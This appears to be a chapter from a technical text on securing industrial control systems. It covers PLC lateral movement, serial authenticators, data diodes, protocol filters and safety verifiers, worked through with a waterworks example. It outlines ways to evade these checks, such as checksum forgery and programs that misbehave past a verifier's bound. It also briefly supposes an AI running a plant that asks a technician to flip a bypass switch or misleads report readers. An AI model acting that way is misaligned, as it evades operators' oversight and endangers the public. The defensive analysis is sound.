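In larger plants, engineers often place one PLC behind another. The inner PLC's only network connection may be a serial line or a simple link to the outer one, and owners tend to treat the outer PLC as a barrier. Forescout's *Deep Lateral Movement in OT Networks* tested that assumption in 2023. "Lateral movement" means going from one compromised device to another, and "deep" refers to movement among controllers.

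The researchers built a model of a movable bridge's controls, using PLCs from three manufacturers, in which nobody could connect directly to the most important controllers or the safety systems. They still reached the inner controllers by starting from the outer equipment, and could have closed the bridge at full speed with its safety systems disabled. They used two previously undisclosed flaws, for which the manufacturer has since issued advice.

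Forescout concludes that owners wrongly treat serial lines, point-to-point links and radio as immune to the problems of ordinary networks. A link that is meant to carry only a few values can still give an intruder a foothold in the device at the other end. PLCs often serve as the border between parts of a plant without the protection an ordinary computer in the same place would have. Guidance from vendors and regulators may even encourage using them this way.

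The work was a laboratory demonstration, and Forescout sells products that monitor such networks, so it gives little evidence of how often attackers do this. Its point about placement holds however common such attacks are. If PLC A can send messages to PLC B, the link between them is a route to B's actuators that bypasses a gateway between the control room and B. SoS-VO's *OT Network Security Myths Busted in a Pair of Hacks* covers this study and another that found similar problems with wireless devices. Fixing individual flaws may not be enough either. Derbyshire (2025), in *Industrial Ouroboros*, notes that most known ways of moving between PLCs rely on chains of flaws that manufacturers can patch, and presents one designed not to rely on them.

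For direct Ethernet links across sensitive borders, Forescout suggests a dedicated firewall that inspects message contents. For similar serial links, it suggests only an inline tap, which copies traffic to a separate system for analysis. A tap can reveal a problem but cannot block a command, so an owner who wants to block commands on a serial link needs more than Forescout suggests.

### Routes that have to stay open

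Some routes in the table are safety measures, so closing or guarding every one, including the hand switch, can be dangerous, even though complete mediation would suggest it. An emergency stop button must cut the power even if the PLC has crashed and the gateway is blocking every message. Technicians must be able to run a pump by hand when the electronics fail.

When the central computer at Maroochy could no longer control the pumping stations, the council sent workers to run the pumps by hand. According to Idaho National Laboratory, this was not enough to prevent the overflow on 26 March 2000. But a gateway that blocked manual control would have removed the only remaining way to operate the pumps.

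Wrongly refusing a command to a sewage pump can cause a spill, so the advice from computing to refuse by default has to be adapted here. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend it because a mistake then shows up as a refusal, which they regard as safe and likely to be noticed quickly. That is usually right for a file on a computer.

McLaughlin and colleagues suggest a physical switch in the plant that bypasses their verifier when someone needs immediate access to the PLC, and compare it to the emergency stop buttons on heavy machinery. The switch is a deliberate way around the protection, so its safety depends on who can reach it.

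An emergency stop can only remove power, so leaving it outside the gateway gives nobody a new way to overflow the tank, though it does let someone at the site cut off the town's supply. Hand operation needs more care because it can also start the pump. At the waterworks, the designer could let the hand switch bypass the PLC and the control-room gateways but keep the float switch in the circuit. A technician could then fill the tank by hand, but not beyond the float switch's limit. If the float switch stuck in the "full" position, the technician would need another override, perhaps a key switch that works only while held.

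Leaving these routes open is less risky than it might appear from the table, because an attacker has to be on site to use them. Someone who breaks into a pumping station can misuse only that station, whereas Boden used a radio to interfere with stations around the district from his car. A designer can reasonably put gateways on every route that works from a distance and rely on locks, alarms and staff for the rest.

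A proof about the gateway would then apply only to messages from outside the site. That covers most of what matters for an AI system that runs the plant from a control room, because the system cannot turn a switch itself. But it could ask a technician to turn one, and a technician used to following its instructions might do so.

If the gateway causes delays or false refusals, someone will eventually leave the bypass switch in the bypass position, as owners of other protected machines have done, and commands will again reach the equipment unchecked. The control room should therefore display the switch's position, using a line that the gateway does not control.

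## Using existing encryptors, data diodes and protocol filters

Once an owner has chosen where to put a gateway, three existing kinds of equipment are available. Serial encryptors and authenticators work in pairs, and the authenticators confirm who sent a command. Protocol filters check each command against a list of permitted types. A data diode lets data travel in only one direction. It neither authenticates nor filters commands, but it makes both unnecessary on a line that carries only readings. None of this equipment normally checks whether a command's physical effect is safe.

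### Why the receiving box has to wait

An encryptor scrambles a message so that outsiders cannot read it. An authenticator attaches a tag, a short code that the sending box computes from the message and a secret key. Many products do both, but the tag matters more at the waterworks because an intruder can often learn the state of a plant by looking at it. Solomakhin, Tsang and Smith, in *Predictive YASIR*, give the example of a dam whose open flood gates anyone can see.

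Encryption alone does not prevent forgery. With one common method, flipping a bit of the encrypted message flips the same bit of the decrypted one, so an intruder who can guess what a command contains can alter it and adjust the checksum to match without the key. Buyers therefore need to check that a device also attaches an authentication tag, which lets the receiver detect changes. *YASIR* (Tsang and Smith, 2008) compares two models of a serial device from Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories (SEL), an American maker of power equipment, and only one of them attached a tag.

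The tag causes a delay because the receiving box holds each message until it has checked the tag, a practice called hold-back. The box cannot verify a command until the whole message and tag have arrived, and it cannot take back characters it has already passed to the PLC. Putting the tag at the front would not remove the delay, because the sending box needs the whole message before it can compute the tag.

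Serial lines often send 11 bits per character: a start bit, eight data bits, a parity bit that catches some errors, and a stop bit. A Modbus command that writes one value is 8 characters long, or 88 bits. Sending it takes about 9 ms at 9,600 bits per second and 73 ms at 1,200, a speed some old telephone and radio links still use. A 16-character tag adds about 18 ms at the faster speed and 147 ms at the slower one. The receiving box then takes another 9 ms or 73 ms to repeat the command to the PLC.

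If the sending box forwards each character as it arrives, the PLC gets the complete command about 27 ms late at 9,600 bits per second and 220 ms late at 1,200. If the sending box also waits for the whole message, the delays grow to 37 ms and 293 ms. The delay increases with message length. Tsang and Smith put a typical message at about 20 characters, but some protocols allow more than 250, and a 250-character message would arrive 2.4 seconds late at 1,200 bits per second.

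### Releasing the message before the check is finished

The American Gas Association (AGA) tried to shorten the wait with AGA 12, its recommendations for protecting gas companies' serial links. Part 2 specifies a retrofit device for these links. *Low-Latency Cryptographic Protection for SCADA Communications* (Wright, Kinast and McCarty, 2004) describes the device's fast mode, position embedding, which relies on the checksum test that the old equipment already performs.

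The sending box encrypts the message in blocks of 16 characters, in a way that depends on each block's position and the message's number. The receiving box decrypts each block and forwards it at once, before the tag arrives. If an intruder has altered a block or moved it from another message, the block decrypts to random characters. The checksum then almost always fails, and the PLC discards the message. Each box waits for only one block, so the pair adds at most 32 characters of delay, however long the message is.

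A forgery gets past a 16-bit checksum about once in 65,536 attempts. Wright and colleagues argue that a slow line makes this acceptable, because the receiving box still checks the tag afterwards and can raise an alarm. If a forged message takes 40 characters, 65,536 attempts would take nearly seven hours at 1,200 bits per second and 50 minutes at 9,600, with alarms starting from the first attempt.

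Tsang and Smith object that the accepted minimum at the time was one chance in 2<sup>80</sup>, and that an alarm after the PLC has acted is too late. They also point out that the security proof does not cover an insider who can choose which messages the sending box encrypts. Wright and colleagues left that case out deliberately, because they thought someone with such access could do more damage in other ways. Their reasoning mostly holds for the waterworks, since anyone who can feed messages to the control-room box can order the pump to start. The checksum is the more serious weakness, particularly at a site where nobody answers alarms at night.

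Tsang and Smith's own design, YASIR, still uses the PLC's checksum but adds a full-strength tag. The sending box passes characters on as they arrive, then adds a 12-character tag and a 4-character message number. The receiving box relays the message 14 characters late, so the whole tag has arrived before it has to relay the last character. It sends that character unchanged if the tag is right. Otherwise it sends a different character, which spoils the checksum, and the PLC discards the message.

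The message number prevents an intruder from recording a genuine "start" command and sending it again later. It can follow the tag because the receiving box keeps its own count and predicts the next number. The sending box needs up to 4 character times to detect where a message begins or ends, so the total delay is at most 18 character times. Tsang and Smith derive this figure from the design and also built a prototype on a microcontroller.

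YASIR works only where the old equipment discards messages with a bad checksum or the wrong length, as most protocols require. A refused command also looks like line noise at the PLC, so people can notice an attack only if the gateway keeps its own log.

Predictive YASIR, from 2010, reduces delay a little further. The sending box uses a record of past messages to predict the rest of a new one from its first few characters. It sends the prediction ahead if it is at least 50% likely to be right. If the prediction is wrong, it signals the receiving box how many characters to discard. A wrong prediction cannot start the pump, because the receiving box withholds the final character until it has checked the tag against the completed message.

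In a simulation by Solomakhin and colleagues, the average delay on Modbus/ASCII, the text form of Modbus, fell from 16 characters to 13.55. The simulation used messages from a laboratory recording and assumed instant computation and an error-free line. This approach can't reduce the delay much further because the 12-character tag depends on the entire message, so no box can send any of the tag early.

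The table converts these figures into milliseconds at 1,200 bits per second. At 9,600 the delays are one-eighth as long.

| Design | Characters of delay | 8-character command | 20-character message | 250-character message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold-back at the receiver, 16-character tag | Message length plus 16 | 220 ms | 330 ms | 2,438 ms |
| AGA 12 position embedding | Up to 32 | 293 ms | 293 ms | 293 ms |
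| YASIR | Up to 18 | 165 ms | 165 ms | 165 ms |
| Predictive YASIR (simulated average) | 13.55 | 124 ms | 124 ms | 124 ms |

For the short command that starts the pump, position embedding is no faster than plain hold-back. YASIR saves 55 ms, mostly because its tag is shorter. These designs are more useful for long messages, which at the waterworks are mainly reports going back to the control room.

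### What the US government tests measured

Real products were much slower than these figures suggest. Hadley, Huston and Edgar (2007), in *AGA-12, Part 2 Performance Test Results*, tested encryptors from two unnamed makers for the US Department of Energy. They connected them to a protective relay, a PLC and a remote terminal unit at PNNL, and timed requests and replies at speeds from 1,200 to 19,200 bits per second.

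With the better-performing boxes, a single request and reply in DNP3, a protocol common in the electricity industry, took 416 ms longer at 2,400 bits per second and 38 ms longer at 19,200. A DNP3 control command, which usually involves one exchange to select the switch and another to operate it, took almost a second longer at 2,400 bits per second and 62 ms longer at 19,200.

Modbus did worse than DNP3. At 1,200 bits per second, the average wait for a reply rose from 0.11 seconds to 2.29 seconds, and at 9,600 it rose from 0.02 seconds to about 0.32. Hadley and colleagues attribute the difference to Modbus's reliance on timing. Its compact serial form marks the end of a message with a silence as long as it takes to send three and a half characters, while DNP3 messages include their length.

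In theory, position embedding should add about 0.6 seconds to a request and reply at 1,200 bits per second, but the measured addition was nearly four times as long. Part of the gap comes from the extra characters that wrap each message. *Tutorial*, by Hurd, Smith and Leischner, two of whom worked for SEL, gives a formula for the delay under a later draft standard based on AGA 12. The delay is 12 characters for a header, 5 to 36 for a trailer, the length of the message itself and 16 more. An 8-character command would then arrive 41 to 72 characters late, or 376 to 660 ms at 1,200 bits per second. Even doubled for the reply, that is less than the measured figure, so the rest probably came from how the makers built the boxes. Hadley and colleagues also found position embedding no faster in practice than ordinary hold-back, contrary to the designers' model, and suggested examining the source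 code.

One maker's boxes did not work at all at 1,200 bits per second. They also repeatedly went out of service unless the testers disconnected the data cables before changing a setting. A box in that state passes no readings or commands, so Hadley and colleagues compare it to a failed modem. Both makers' boxes recovered properly after power cuts and line failures. The laboratory had no equipment for adding noise to the line, which Hadley and colleagues consider a significant gap.

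The waterworks could probably tolerate these delays. The water level changes over minutes, and the PLC stops the pump at the set level without waiting for the control room. Gas companies, for which AGA designed the standard, typically ask each site for readings every 60 to 90 seconds. The delays become a problem when many sites share one channel and the control room polls them in turn. At the measured Modbus speeds, a round of ten sites at 1,200 bits per second would take 23 seconds instead of one. Electricity companies commonly make several requests every 2 to 4 seconds and could not accept such a delay. Some messages inside substations have time limits of 10 ms or less.

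These results are nearly twenty years old and come from products built to drafts. Newer products may well be faster, but an owner should ask the seller for the same measurements at the line's actual speed, then repeat them on spare equipment.

### Keys, and what became of the standards

Managing the encryptors may have been a bigger obstacle than delay. Peterson (2005), in *Protocol for SCADA field communications*, a security consultant's review of the AGA 12 draft, considers a company with two encryptors in its control centre and one at each of 50 sites. Every pair that communicates needs its own key, so staff would have to create 100 random 256-bit keys and load them by hand. Replacing one control-centre encryptor would mean loading a new key at all 50 sites. Staff would also have to update a table in each encryptor showing which encryptor protects which device.

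By the same count, Maroochy Shire's two monitoring computers and 142 pumping stations would have needed 284 keys, before allowing for messages between stations. Cancelling that many keys when a contractor's supervisor leaves would be a lot of work. Peterson recommended digital certificates, which let a new box prove its identity without any change to the others, and advised against going beyond a trial without them. He also doubted there was a market for a $500 serial encryptor, because his clients faced more pressing risks.

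AGA 12 survived mainly through its successors. The developers of ScadaSafe, a free implementation sponsored by Cisco, announced its last release in May 2006, when they expected the gas association to publish Part 2 soon. In 2007, Hurd and colleagues still described the document as incomplete. By then the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) was basing its own draft on it. The institute published the result, IEEE 1711, as a trial-use standard (IEEE, 2011) and withdrew it in March 2014.

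Its replacement took another twelve years. IEEE (2026) released IEEE 1711.1-2025 on 11 March 2026, after a ballot that PAC World's *IEEE PSCC Update* called complex. The standard defines a protocol for authenticating messages on serial links, with optional encryption, and keeps the gas association's abbreviation, SSPP.

PNNL developed a rival protocol, the Secure SCADA Communications Protocol (SSCP), which adds a unique identifier and a tag to each message. SSCP can leave the message readable, so technicians can still diagnose faults with a line analyser. The Department of Energy stressed this advantage in a fact sheet. The department's *Hallmark Cryptographic Serial Communication* describes an SEL circuit card that runs SSCP, intended for manufacturers to build into their products. The separate-box version that Tsang and Smith reviewed used hold-back, so it did not solve the delay problem.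 IEEE (2019) adopted SSCP as IEEE 1711.2, which is still active.

A utility that wants to authenticate its serial lines in late 2026 therefore has two current IEEE standards to choose from. *Secure Communications for OT*, a list from IEEE's Power and Energy Society, includes both, though it still describes 1711.1 as under development. Neither standard specifies hardware, so the utility has to find a maker that supports one of them, and that support doesn't guarantee any particular speed or reliability.

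### Hiding the tag in a faster network

Hold-back is hardly a problem on Ethernet. A 1,380-character message takes about a tenth of a millisecond to arrive at 100 million bits per second, so a box can store, check and forward it almost at once. The harder problem is where to put the tag without disrupting equipment built for the original message format.

*Retrofitting Integrity Protection into Unused Header Fields of Legacy Industrial Protocols* (Wagner, Rothaug and colleagues, 2023) describes RePeL, software that writes the integrity tag into parts of the message header that no longer serve a purpose. In Modbus TCP, the version of Modbus for IP networks, a 16-bit number matches replies to requests. The standard allows only 16 unanswered requests at a time, so 4 bits are enough and 12 are free. Another 16 bits are always zero, and 8 more identify serial devices behind a converter, which Wagner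 and colleagues consider rare today, for a total of 36 bits. They count up to 40 in PROFINET and 63 in EtherNet/IP, a protocol that Rockwell's equipment uses. The receiving box checks the tag, restores the original header values and discards any message that fails the check.

When RePeL ran on a cheap single-board computer placed in the line, the delay mostly stayed under 1 ms, though it varied more than when the devices did the work themselves. Running RePeL directly on a slow embedded processor took 23 to 137 ms, depending on message length, which is several PLC scan cycles.

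The short tag is the main weakness. An intruder sending 1,000 guesses a second would need about two years on average to guess a 36-bit tag, long enough for operators to notice the alarms. But 8 of those bits normally identify serial devices and are not always free. Forescout estimates that there are 10 million serial-to-IP converters, which suggests that old serial equipment behind a converter is less rare than Wagner and colleagues assume, even if many converters carry other protocols. A waterworks connected that way would have a 28-bit tag, which the same intruder would guess in about three days on average. The box would need to block the sender after a few failures.

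Cryptographic methods also go out of date while the plant keeps running. AGA 12 and YASIR both compute tags with SHA-1, which NIST intends to phase out by the end of 2030. Frauenschläger and Mottok propose a gateway whose cryptographic software the owner can replace without changing anything else. They want one central place to set the methods and key lengths for the whole plant, because staff usually have to configure each device separately. That would also ease the key-loading work that Peterson described.

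### Data diodes

A data diode is a link that can physically carry signals in only one direction. In the usual design, a single optical fibre joins a box with a light source to a box with a light detector. The receiving box has nothing that can emit light into the fibre, so no software fault or stolen password can make it send a message back. US nuclear power plants use one-way devices of this kind to isolate their most important digital systems.

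Most network protocols require replies, which a data diode cannot carry, so manufacturers put a small computer on each side. The inner computer communicates with the plant equipment as usual and collects its readings, and the outer computer provides copies on request. The outer computer cannot request a lost message again, so the inner one sends important data more than once or adds error-correction data.

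Old serial equipment needs the same workaround. Many field devices send data only when the control room requests it, as Tsang and Smith note. A diode placed directly in the waterworks' serial line would block these requests, so the PLC would send nothing. The company would have to add a small computer at the site that requests the water level from the PLC every few seconds and sends the readings out through the diode.

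With a diode in place, operators could watch the tank from miles away, and nobody could reach the PLC over that line. A diode would also suit an AI system whose only task is to watch the plant and report faults, although the system could still cause harm by misleading the people who read its reports.

A data diode cannot filter commands because it does not inspect them. If it points out of the site, it blocks every incoming command, genuine or forged. If it points into the site, it lets them all through, and the operators cannot see the result. A company could fit two diodes, one in each direction, but it would then depend on software to check the incoming messages, so it would still need a gateway.

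Some sites could do without remote commands. At the waterworks, operators mainly need the line to override the PLC or change the stopping level. If each of the company's 100 sites needed one such change a month, and a technician took two hours to make it in person at $100 an hour, the visits would cost $240,000 a year. Over ten years, that is about four times the $570,000 estimated earlier for authenticating gateways. The company would also lose the ability to stop a pump quickly from the control room. A site that needs a change only once a year would be a much better candidate for doing without remote commands.

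### Protocol filters

An ordinary firewall mainly controls which computers can communicate and on which port, a number that identifies the type of service. This is too coarse for control traffic. Modbus TCP normally uses one port for everything, so a firewall that lets the control room read the tank level also lets it write to the PLC. A protocol filter also inspects the message's contents.

The second character of the 8-character Modbus command is the function code, which gives the type of operation. The next two characters give an address in the PLC's memory, and the two after that give the value to write there. Function code 3 reads registers, which are memory cells that hold numbers. Code 5 switches a single output on or off, and code 6 writes a single register. Code 15 writes several outputs at once, and code 16 writes several registers at once.

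Suppose that the waterworks tank is 500 cm deep. The PLC keeps its readings in registers 1 to 5, takes orders for the pump at output 1, and stores the stopping level, in centimetres, in register 10. A filter on the control-room line could use these rules:

| Message | Function code | Address | Permitted values | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the level and the pump's state | 3 | Registers 1 to 5 | Not applicable | Pass |
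| Start or stop the pump | 5 | Output 1 | On or off | Pass |
| Change the stopping level | 6 | Register 10 | 200 to 450 | Pass |
| Write several values at once | 15 or 16 | Any | None | Refuse |
| Anything else, including program uploads | Any other | Any | None | Refuse |

The fifth rule already refuses everything the fourth does, but the fourth is worth stating because code 16 can also write to register 10. An engineer who later permits code 16 for another purpose would create a way around the 450 cm limit.

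It is easy to make small errors in such rules. Many Modbus manuals number registers from 1, while the messages count from 0, so an engineer who copies a number from the manual may protect the register next to the intended one. The filter also cannot determine what a value represents. A reading of 450 could mean 450 centimetres in one PLC and 45.0% full in another, depending on how each was programmed. The only safe way to check a rule is to send test messages while the pump is isolated.

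The same approach works for DNP3, which uses different codes. A DNP3 filter would typically allow the two messages that select and then operate a switch, and block the codes that restart the device.

Private extensions are harder to filter. Some manufacturers carry program uploads and other engineering work inside their own function code, using an unpublished format. A filter that cannot parse the format must either allow or block all of that work. On the control-room line, blocking it is usually right, because engineers can load programs at the site.

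Filters and authenticators work well together in one box. A filter cannot read an encrypted message, so it has to sit inside the receiving box or on the PLC's side of it. If the receiving box uses hold-back, it already has the whole message in memory, so filtering there adds almost no delay. The box could also answer a refused command with an error message, so the operator learns the reason instead of waiting for a reply that never comes.

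Filtering products are easier to find for Ethernet than for serial lines, for which Forescout suggested only a tap. An owner with serial equipment may have to build a filter into the authenticating box or commission one.

The example rules would stop crude abuse, such as an attempt to set the stopping level at 600 cm, above the brim, but they would pass some dangerous commands. Suppose that a crew has opened an inspection hatch 350 cm up the side of the tank to replace its seal, and that the operators have lowered the stopping level to 300 cm for the week. If a message then sets register 10 to 450, the filter passes it because the function code, address and value are all on the permitted list. The pump keeps running and water pours out of the hatch, far below the float switch near the top of the tank.

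A week later, after the crew has closed the hatch, an operator sends the same eight characters to return the plant to normal, and they do no harm. A filter that checks only the message cannot distinguish the two cases. The company could lower the filter's limit to 300 cm during the repair, but someone would have to change the rule for every such job and remember to change it back. A filter that tracked the plant's physical state could distinguish the cases if it had a reading of the water level and some way of detecting whether the hatch was open.

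## Checking programs and commands against physical safety rules

The filter at the waterworks passed the message that flooded the open hatch because its rules described only messages. A physical safety rule describes the state of the plant, and might require that the pump never run when the water is at 480 cm or higher, or at 300 cm or higher with the hatch open. A gateway can apply such a rule to a PLC program once, before the PLC loads it, or to each command as someone sends it. Checking a program can take several minutes because the PLC keeps running its old program during the check, but checking a command has to be much faster because an operator who presses "stop" expects the pump to stop right away.

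### Writing a rule that a machine can check

An engineer must first turn the rule into a safety property, a precise statement of what must never happen. McLaughlin and colleagues, whose Trusted Safety Verifier checks programs on their way to a PLC, write theirs in linear temporal logic. This notation adds a few symbols for time to the ordinary "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if ... then" (→). G means "at every step" and F means "at this step or a later one", where a step is one scan cycle. For a crossing whose two streets have green lights g1 and g2, the rule is G ¬(g1 ∧ g2), which means the two greens are never on together.

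Three rules for the waterworks might look like this:

| Rule | Formula | What the checker must be able to read |
|---|---|---|
| The pump never runs at 480 cm or above | G (full → ¬pump) | Water level |
| The pump never runs with the hatch open and the water at 300 cm or above | G ((hatch ∧ above300) → ¬pump) | Water level and a switch on the hatch |
| When the water falls below 100 cm, the pump runs sooner or later | G (low → F pump) | Water level |

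The third rule is not strictly a safety property, because it requires something to happen eventually. However long the tank has been low, the pump might still start at the next step, so no observation can show that the plant has broken the rule. Engineers would normally replace "sooner or later" with a deadline, which a machine can check.

Rules can also contradict each other. Suppose the engineer adds a rule that the pump must not run when its well is dry, since running dry can damage a pump. When the tank is low and the well is dry, the rules require the pump both to run and to stay off. Someone has to decide in advance which rule takes priority.

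McLaughlin and colleagues tested their verifier on six programs, each with one or two short rules. On an assembly line, the belt must not move while the arm is down. In a parcel sorter, no more than one arm may extend at a time. A railway interlocking must never allow conflicting routes for two trains. These rules all concern things the PLC reads or switches, so the verifier needs no model of the machinery around it. At the waterworks, it could establish that a program switches the pump off when the level reading reaches 480 cm. An engineer would have to determine separately whether the remaining 20 cm is enough to prevent an overflow, because that depends on how the water and pumps behave.

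### Checking a program before the PLC loads it

The verifier works in four stages. The first translates the PLC program into an intermediate language. At the lowest level, a PLC program is a list of simple instructions, and one instruction may change several status bits that the listing does not show. The intermediate language makes every such change a separate statement. For example, a single "and" instruction becomes one statement that loads the input, one that combines it with the running result, and others that update the status bits. Programs written as diagrams end up as the same kind of low-level list, so the verifier covers them too. The prototype was for Siemens PLCs, and another maker's instructions would need a new translator.

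The second stage is symbolic execution, which runs the program on symbols instead of particular readings. McLaughlin and colleagues illustrate it with a program that reads a number x, halves it if it is above 10, and then adds 6. The rule is that the result must never exceed 12. The program has two paths, one giving x/2 + 6 and the other x + 6. Working out where each result exceeds 12 divides all possible inputs into four ranges:

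- up to 6, which is safe;
- above 6 and up to 10, which breaks the rule;
- above 10 and up to 12, which is safe again;
- above 12, which breaks the rule.

The verifier lists the possible paths through a whole scan cycle, each with its condition and results, because trying every 32-bit value separately would mean examining more than four billion cases. It checks only the values at the end of the scan, since the PLC sends its outputs to the machinery only then. A program can therefore break a rule briefly in the middle of a scan and still pass the check.

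A PLC remembers values from one scan to the next, so the verifier must check more than one scan. In the third stage, it builds what McLaughlin and colleagues call a temporal execution graph, in which each arrow stands for one scan. The verifier starts from a state in which every variable is zero, adds a new state for each path the program could take from there, and repeats the process from each new state. Each state also records whether the elementary statements in the rule, such as "the first green is on", are true. If a new state has the same variable values as an existing one, the verifier draws an arrow back to the existing state. In one traffic-light example, this reduced the graph from 24 states to 12.

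In the last stage, a standard model checker searches the graph for any sequence of states that breaks the rule. If it finds none, the verifier passes the program to the PLC. Otherwise, the verifier blocks the program and gives the operators the sequence, called a counterexample.

To test this, McLaughlin and colleagues added a few lines to a working traffic-light program that turned both greens on after the lights had completed one correct sequence. The verifier blocked the program and reported that the violation occurred on the scan where timers 1 to 5 were off and timer 6 changed from on to off. It then ran the program with those timer values, testing the rule after every line, and the test failed after the line that turned on the second green. An engineer would learn when the fault occurs and which instruction causes it, even if an attacker had scrambled the program to make it hard to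 read.

The verifier treats any timer as possibly on or off at any scan, regardless of how long the timer runs, so it covers every possible timing, including some that the real timers could never produce. This caution probably makes it reject some safe programs, such as one that depends on a ten-second timer always finishing before a twenty-second one. In a second example in the paper's appendix, the traffic-light program also fails the rule about the two greens, and McLaughlin and colleagues do not say whether they had altered the code this time.

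### Waiting past the bound

When every new state matches an earlier one, the graph is complete, and the check covers the program's behaviour however long it runs. If the graph grows too large, the verifier stops after a fixed number of scans, called the bound, and checks only the part it has built.

The prototype ran on a Raspberry Pi with a 700 MHz processor. For the traffic-light program, building the graph took about a minute at a bound of 10 and 17 minutes at a bound of 14. On a desktop computer, it took less than ten seconds and two minutes, respectively. Searching the finished graph added at most 90 seconds on the Raspberry Pi. McLaughlin and colleagues report an average total of under three minutes at a bound of 10. In their abstract, they report a worst case of under six minutes, which cannot include the 17 minutes spent building the graph at a bound of 14.

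Each extra scan roughly doubled the time to build the graph. If that continued, a bound of 20 scans would take the Raspberry Pi about 18 hours. That might be tolerable for a program that changes once a year, but it would be too slow for an urgent repair.

A program could behave properly until it passed the bound and then break the rule. McLaughlin and colleagues raise this problem with the example of an attack that counts to 15 first. They answer that the verifier could also reject any program able to produce more than 14 outputs in a row without repeating one, and that the owner could raise the bound if the plant legitimately needed longer sequences. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran, used only three different outputs.

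The answer depends on what counts as a different output. If the verifier compares only the signals sent to the machinery, a program could keep a count in memory without changing those signals. Comparing the stored values as well would detect the count, but it might also reject legitimate programs that count, such as one that records how many hours a pump has run. An owner could reasonably accept those rejections at a plant where programs are short and rarely change. Alternatively, the owner could require programs whose graphs close within the bound, which would give the full guarantee but force engineers to write simpler code.

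Even a complete graph does not cover forged sensor readings, altered firmware or an insider on the plant floor, which McLaughlin and colleagues exclude.

The verifier itself must also work correctly. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. McLaughlin and colleagues reduce it from the whole control system to the PLC and one small computer, which is a large improvement. But that computer runs about 17,900 lines of their own C++, along with Linux, an automatic theorem prover and the model checker. By comparison, the Metamath proof checker that Tegmark and Omohundro cite has about 300 lines.

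A harder problem at the waterworks is that operators keep changing the values a program uses after the verifier has approved it. The PLC stops the pump when the water reaches the level stored in register 10. The program is safe with 450 in the register, but with 600 the tank overflows before the pump stops. One remedy is to write the 480 cm limit into the program itself, so that the pump stops by that level whatever the register holds. Otherwise, something has to check the commands that change the register.

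### Checking commands one at a time

A command that is harmless alone can be harmful in a series. *Domain Specific Stateful Filtering with Worst-Case* describes a test in which researchers wrecked a diesel generator by sending open and close commands to circuit breakers too quickly. Commands to a disconnector, a switch that isolates part of an electrical circuit, also have to arrive in the right order, because moving it while current is flowing produces an electric arc that can injure people nearby. A filter that checks each message separately would pass all of these commands. To refuse the harmful ones, a filter has to be stateful, meaning that it keeps a record of earlier commands or readings.

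McLaughlin presented C2, an early design of this kind for industrial machinery, in *CPS* in 2013. It enforces rules about how operators and controllers may use electromechanical devices. According to *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, McLaughlin's mechanism checks the commands that a PLC sends to the plant. The rules are hard to write mainly because the safe use of one device depends on its mechanical limits and on what nearby devices are doing. McLaughlin evaluated C2 on six representative control systems and reported an overhead below 3.5%. If that is a share of the scan time, C2 adds less than 0.35 ms to a 10 ms scan.

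In *Runtime Enforcement*, Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu give each PLC its own enforcer, the separate secure proxy mentioned earlier. The enforcer handles the sensor readings that reach the PLC, the commands the PLC sends to the machinery, and the PLC's messages to other PLCs. It can allow an action, suppress it, or insert one of its own.

Engineers write the rules as patterns of events over scan cycles. A pattern can require an event within a certain number of scans, require it in each of the next few scans, or forbid it in any of them. These requirements can follow a trigger, as in "if the valve opens, it must close again within so many scans". An algorithm then turns the rule into an enforcer. Lanotte and colleagues prove that the enforcer stops incorrect behaviour, leaves correct behaviour alone, and never locks up the PLC it guards.

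Suppose the waterworks pump raises the water by 2 cm a minute, so the water takes 25 minutes to rise from 450 cm to the brim at 500 cm. The rule could be that once the reading reaches 450 cm, the PLC must switch the pump off within 20 minutes, or 120,000 scans of 10 ms each. This replaces the vague "sooner or later" with a number based on the size of the tank and the power of the pump.

Lanotte and colleagues tested the design on a simplified version of a real water-treatment testbed, with three tanks and three PLCs. They simulated the plant in software, ran the PLC programs on Raspberry Pis, and put the enforcers on separate programmable chips. They infected the PLCs with five pieces of malware. The design assumes each PLC finishes its scan in less than half the time its watchdog timer allows. An old PLC with a long program may not be that fast, so an owner would have to measure its scan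 time first.

### Checking commands against a model of the whole grid

On a power grid, a command may have effects hundreds of miles away, and checking it then requires a model of the network. *CPAC* (Etigowni, Tian and colleagues, 2016) puts the check in the control centre's software, where operators issue their commands. The software calculates what each command would do to the entire grid and refuses it if the result would break a rule. In the paper's example, an operator is not allowed to push a New York transmission line above 100 kV. When he changes the setting of a generator in Boston, the model predicts more than 110 kV on the New York line, and the software refuses the change.

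The calculation starts from the grid's present state. Let x be the voltages across the grid, u the settings that operators control, and λ the arrangement of the network, such as which breakers are open. The equations of the grid link all three. For a small change in the settings (Δu) or the arrangement (Δλ), Etigowni and colleagues estimate the change in the voltages as

Δx ≈ −f<sub>x</sub><sup>−1</sup> (f<sub>u</sub> Δu + f<sub>λ</sub> Δλ)

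where f<sub>x</sub>, f<sub>u</sub> and f<sub>λ</sub> measure how sensitive the equations are to each quantity. This straight-line estimate is best for small changes, and Etigowni and colleagues provide a more detailed version for greater accuracy. The large disturbances that cause blackouts are where the simple version is least reliable.

The rules can be short. One requires the current in every line to stay below 90% of the line's capacity, and another requires the frequency to stay between 59 and 60.5 Hz. The software uses these rules and the state of the grid to work out what each operator may do. On a small test grid with two operators, the range of settings open to Bob depended on the setting Alice had already chosen, which a fixed list of limits, like the one in the waterworks filter, could not express. With one breaker open and Alice's setting between 280 and 350, Bob had only one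 permitted value.

An administrator writes the rules in Prolog, a programming language built on logical statements. Each request passes through four layers:

1. whether the equipment allows the change at all;
2. whether this operator has permission;
3. whether the request would reveal information that the operator should not have;
4. whether circumstances such as the time, the operator's location or a failed generator rule it out.

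Etigowni and colleagues replayed three blackouts on a model of Poland's grid, which has more than 2,700 buses, the points where lines meet. They used the Polish model because other national networks are not public. In the replay of the 2011 blackout in the south-western United States, the software blocked the operator's mistaken command to open a breaker. It also blocked the steps that preceded the blackouts in Florida and Colombia in 2008. In the Florida case, the model predicted that part of the grid would carry 661% of its allowable load. Each decision took under 150 ms, including about 100 ms for the physics calculations.

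These results show that the calculation is fast enough, but they are weaker evidence that the software would have prevented the real blackouts. In Florida, a field engineer investigating a faulty switch disabled two levels of protection at a substation. If he did that by hand at the site, no request would have reached the control centre for the software to check. Etigowni and colleagues also assume that all of the control centre's software can be trusted, so an intruder who had taken it over could switch the check off. The design is better suited to guarding against mistakes or deliberate harm by a person or AI system with a valid account.

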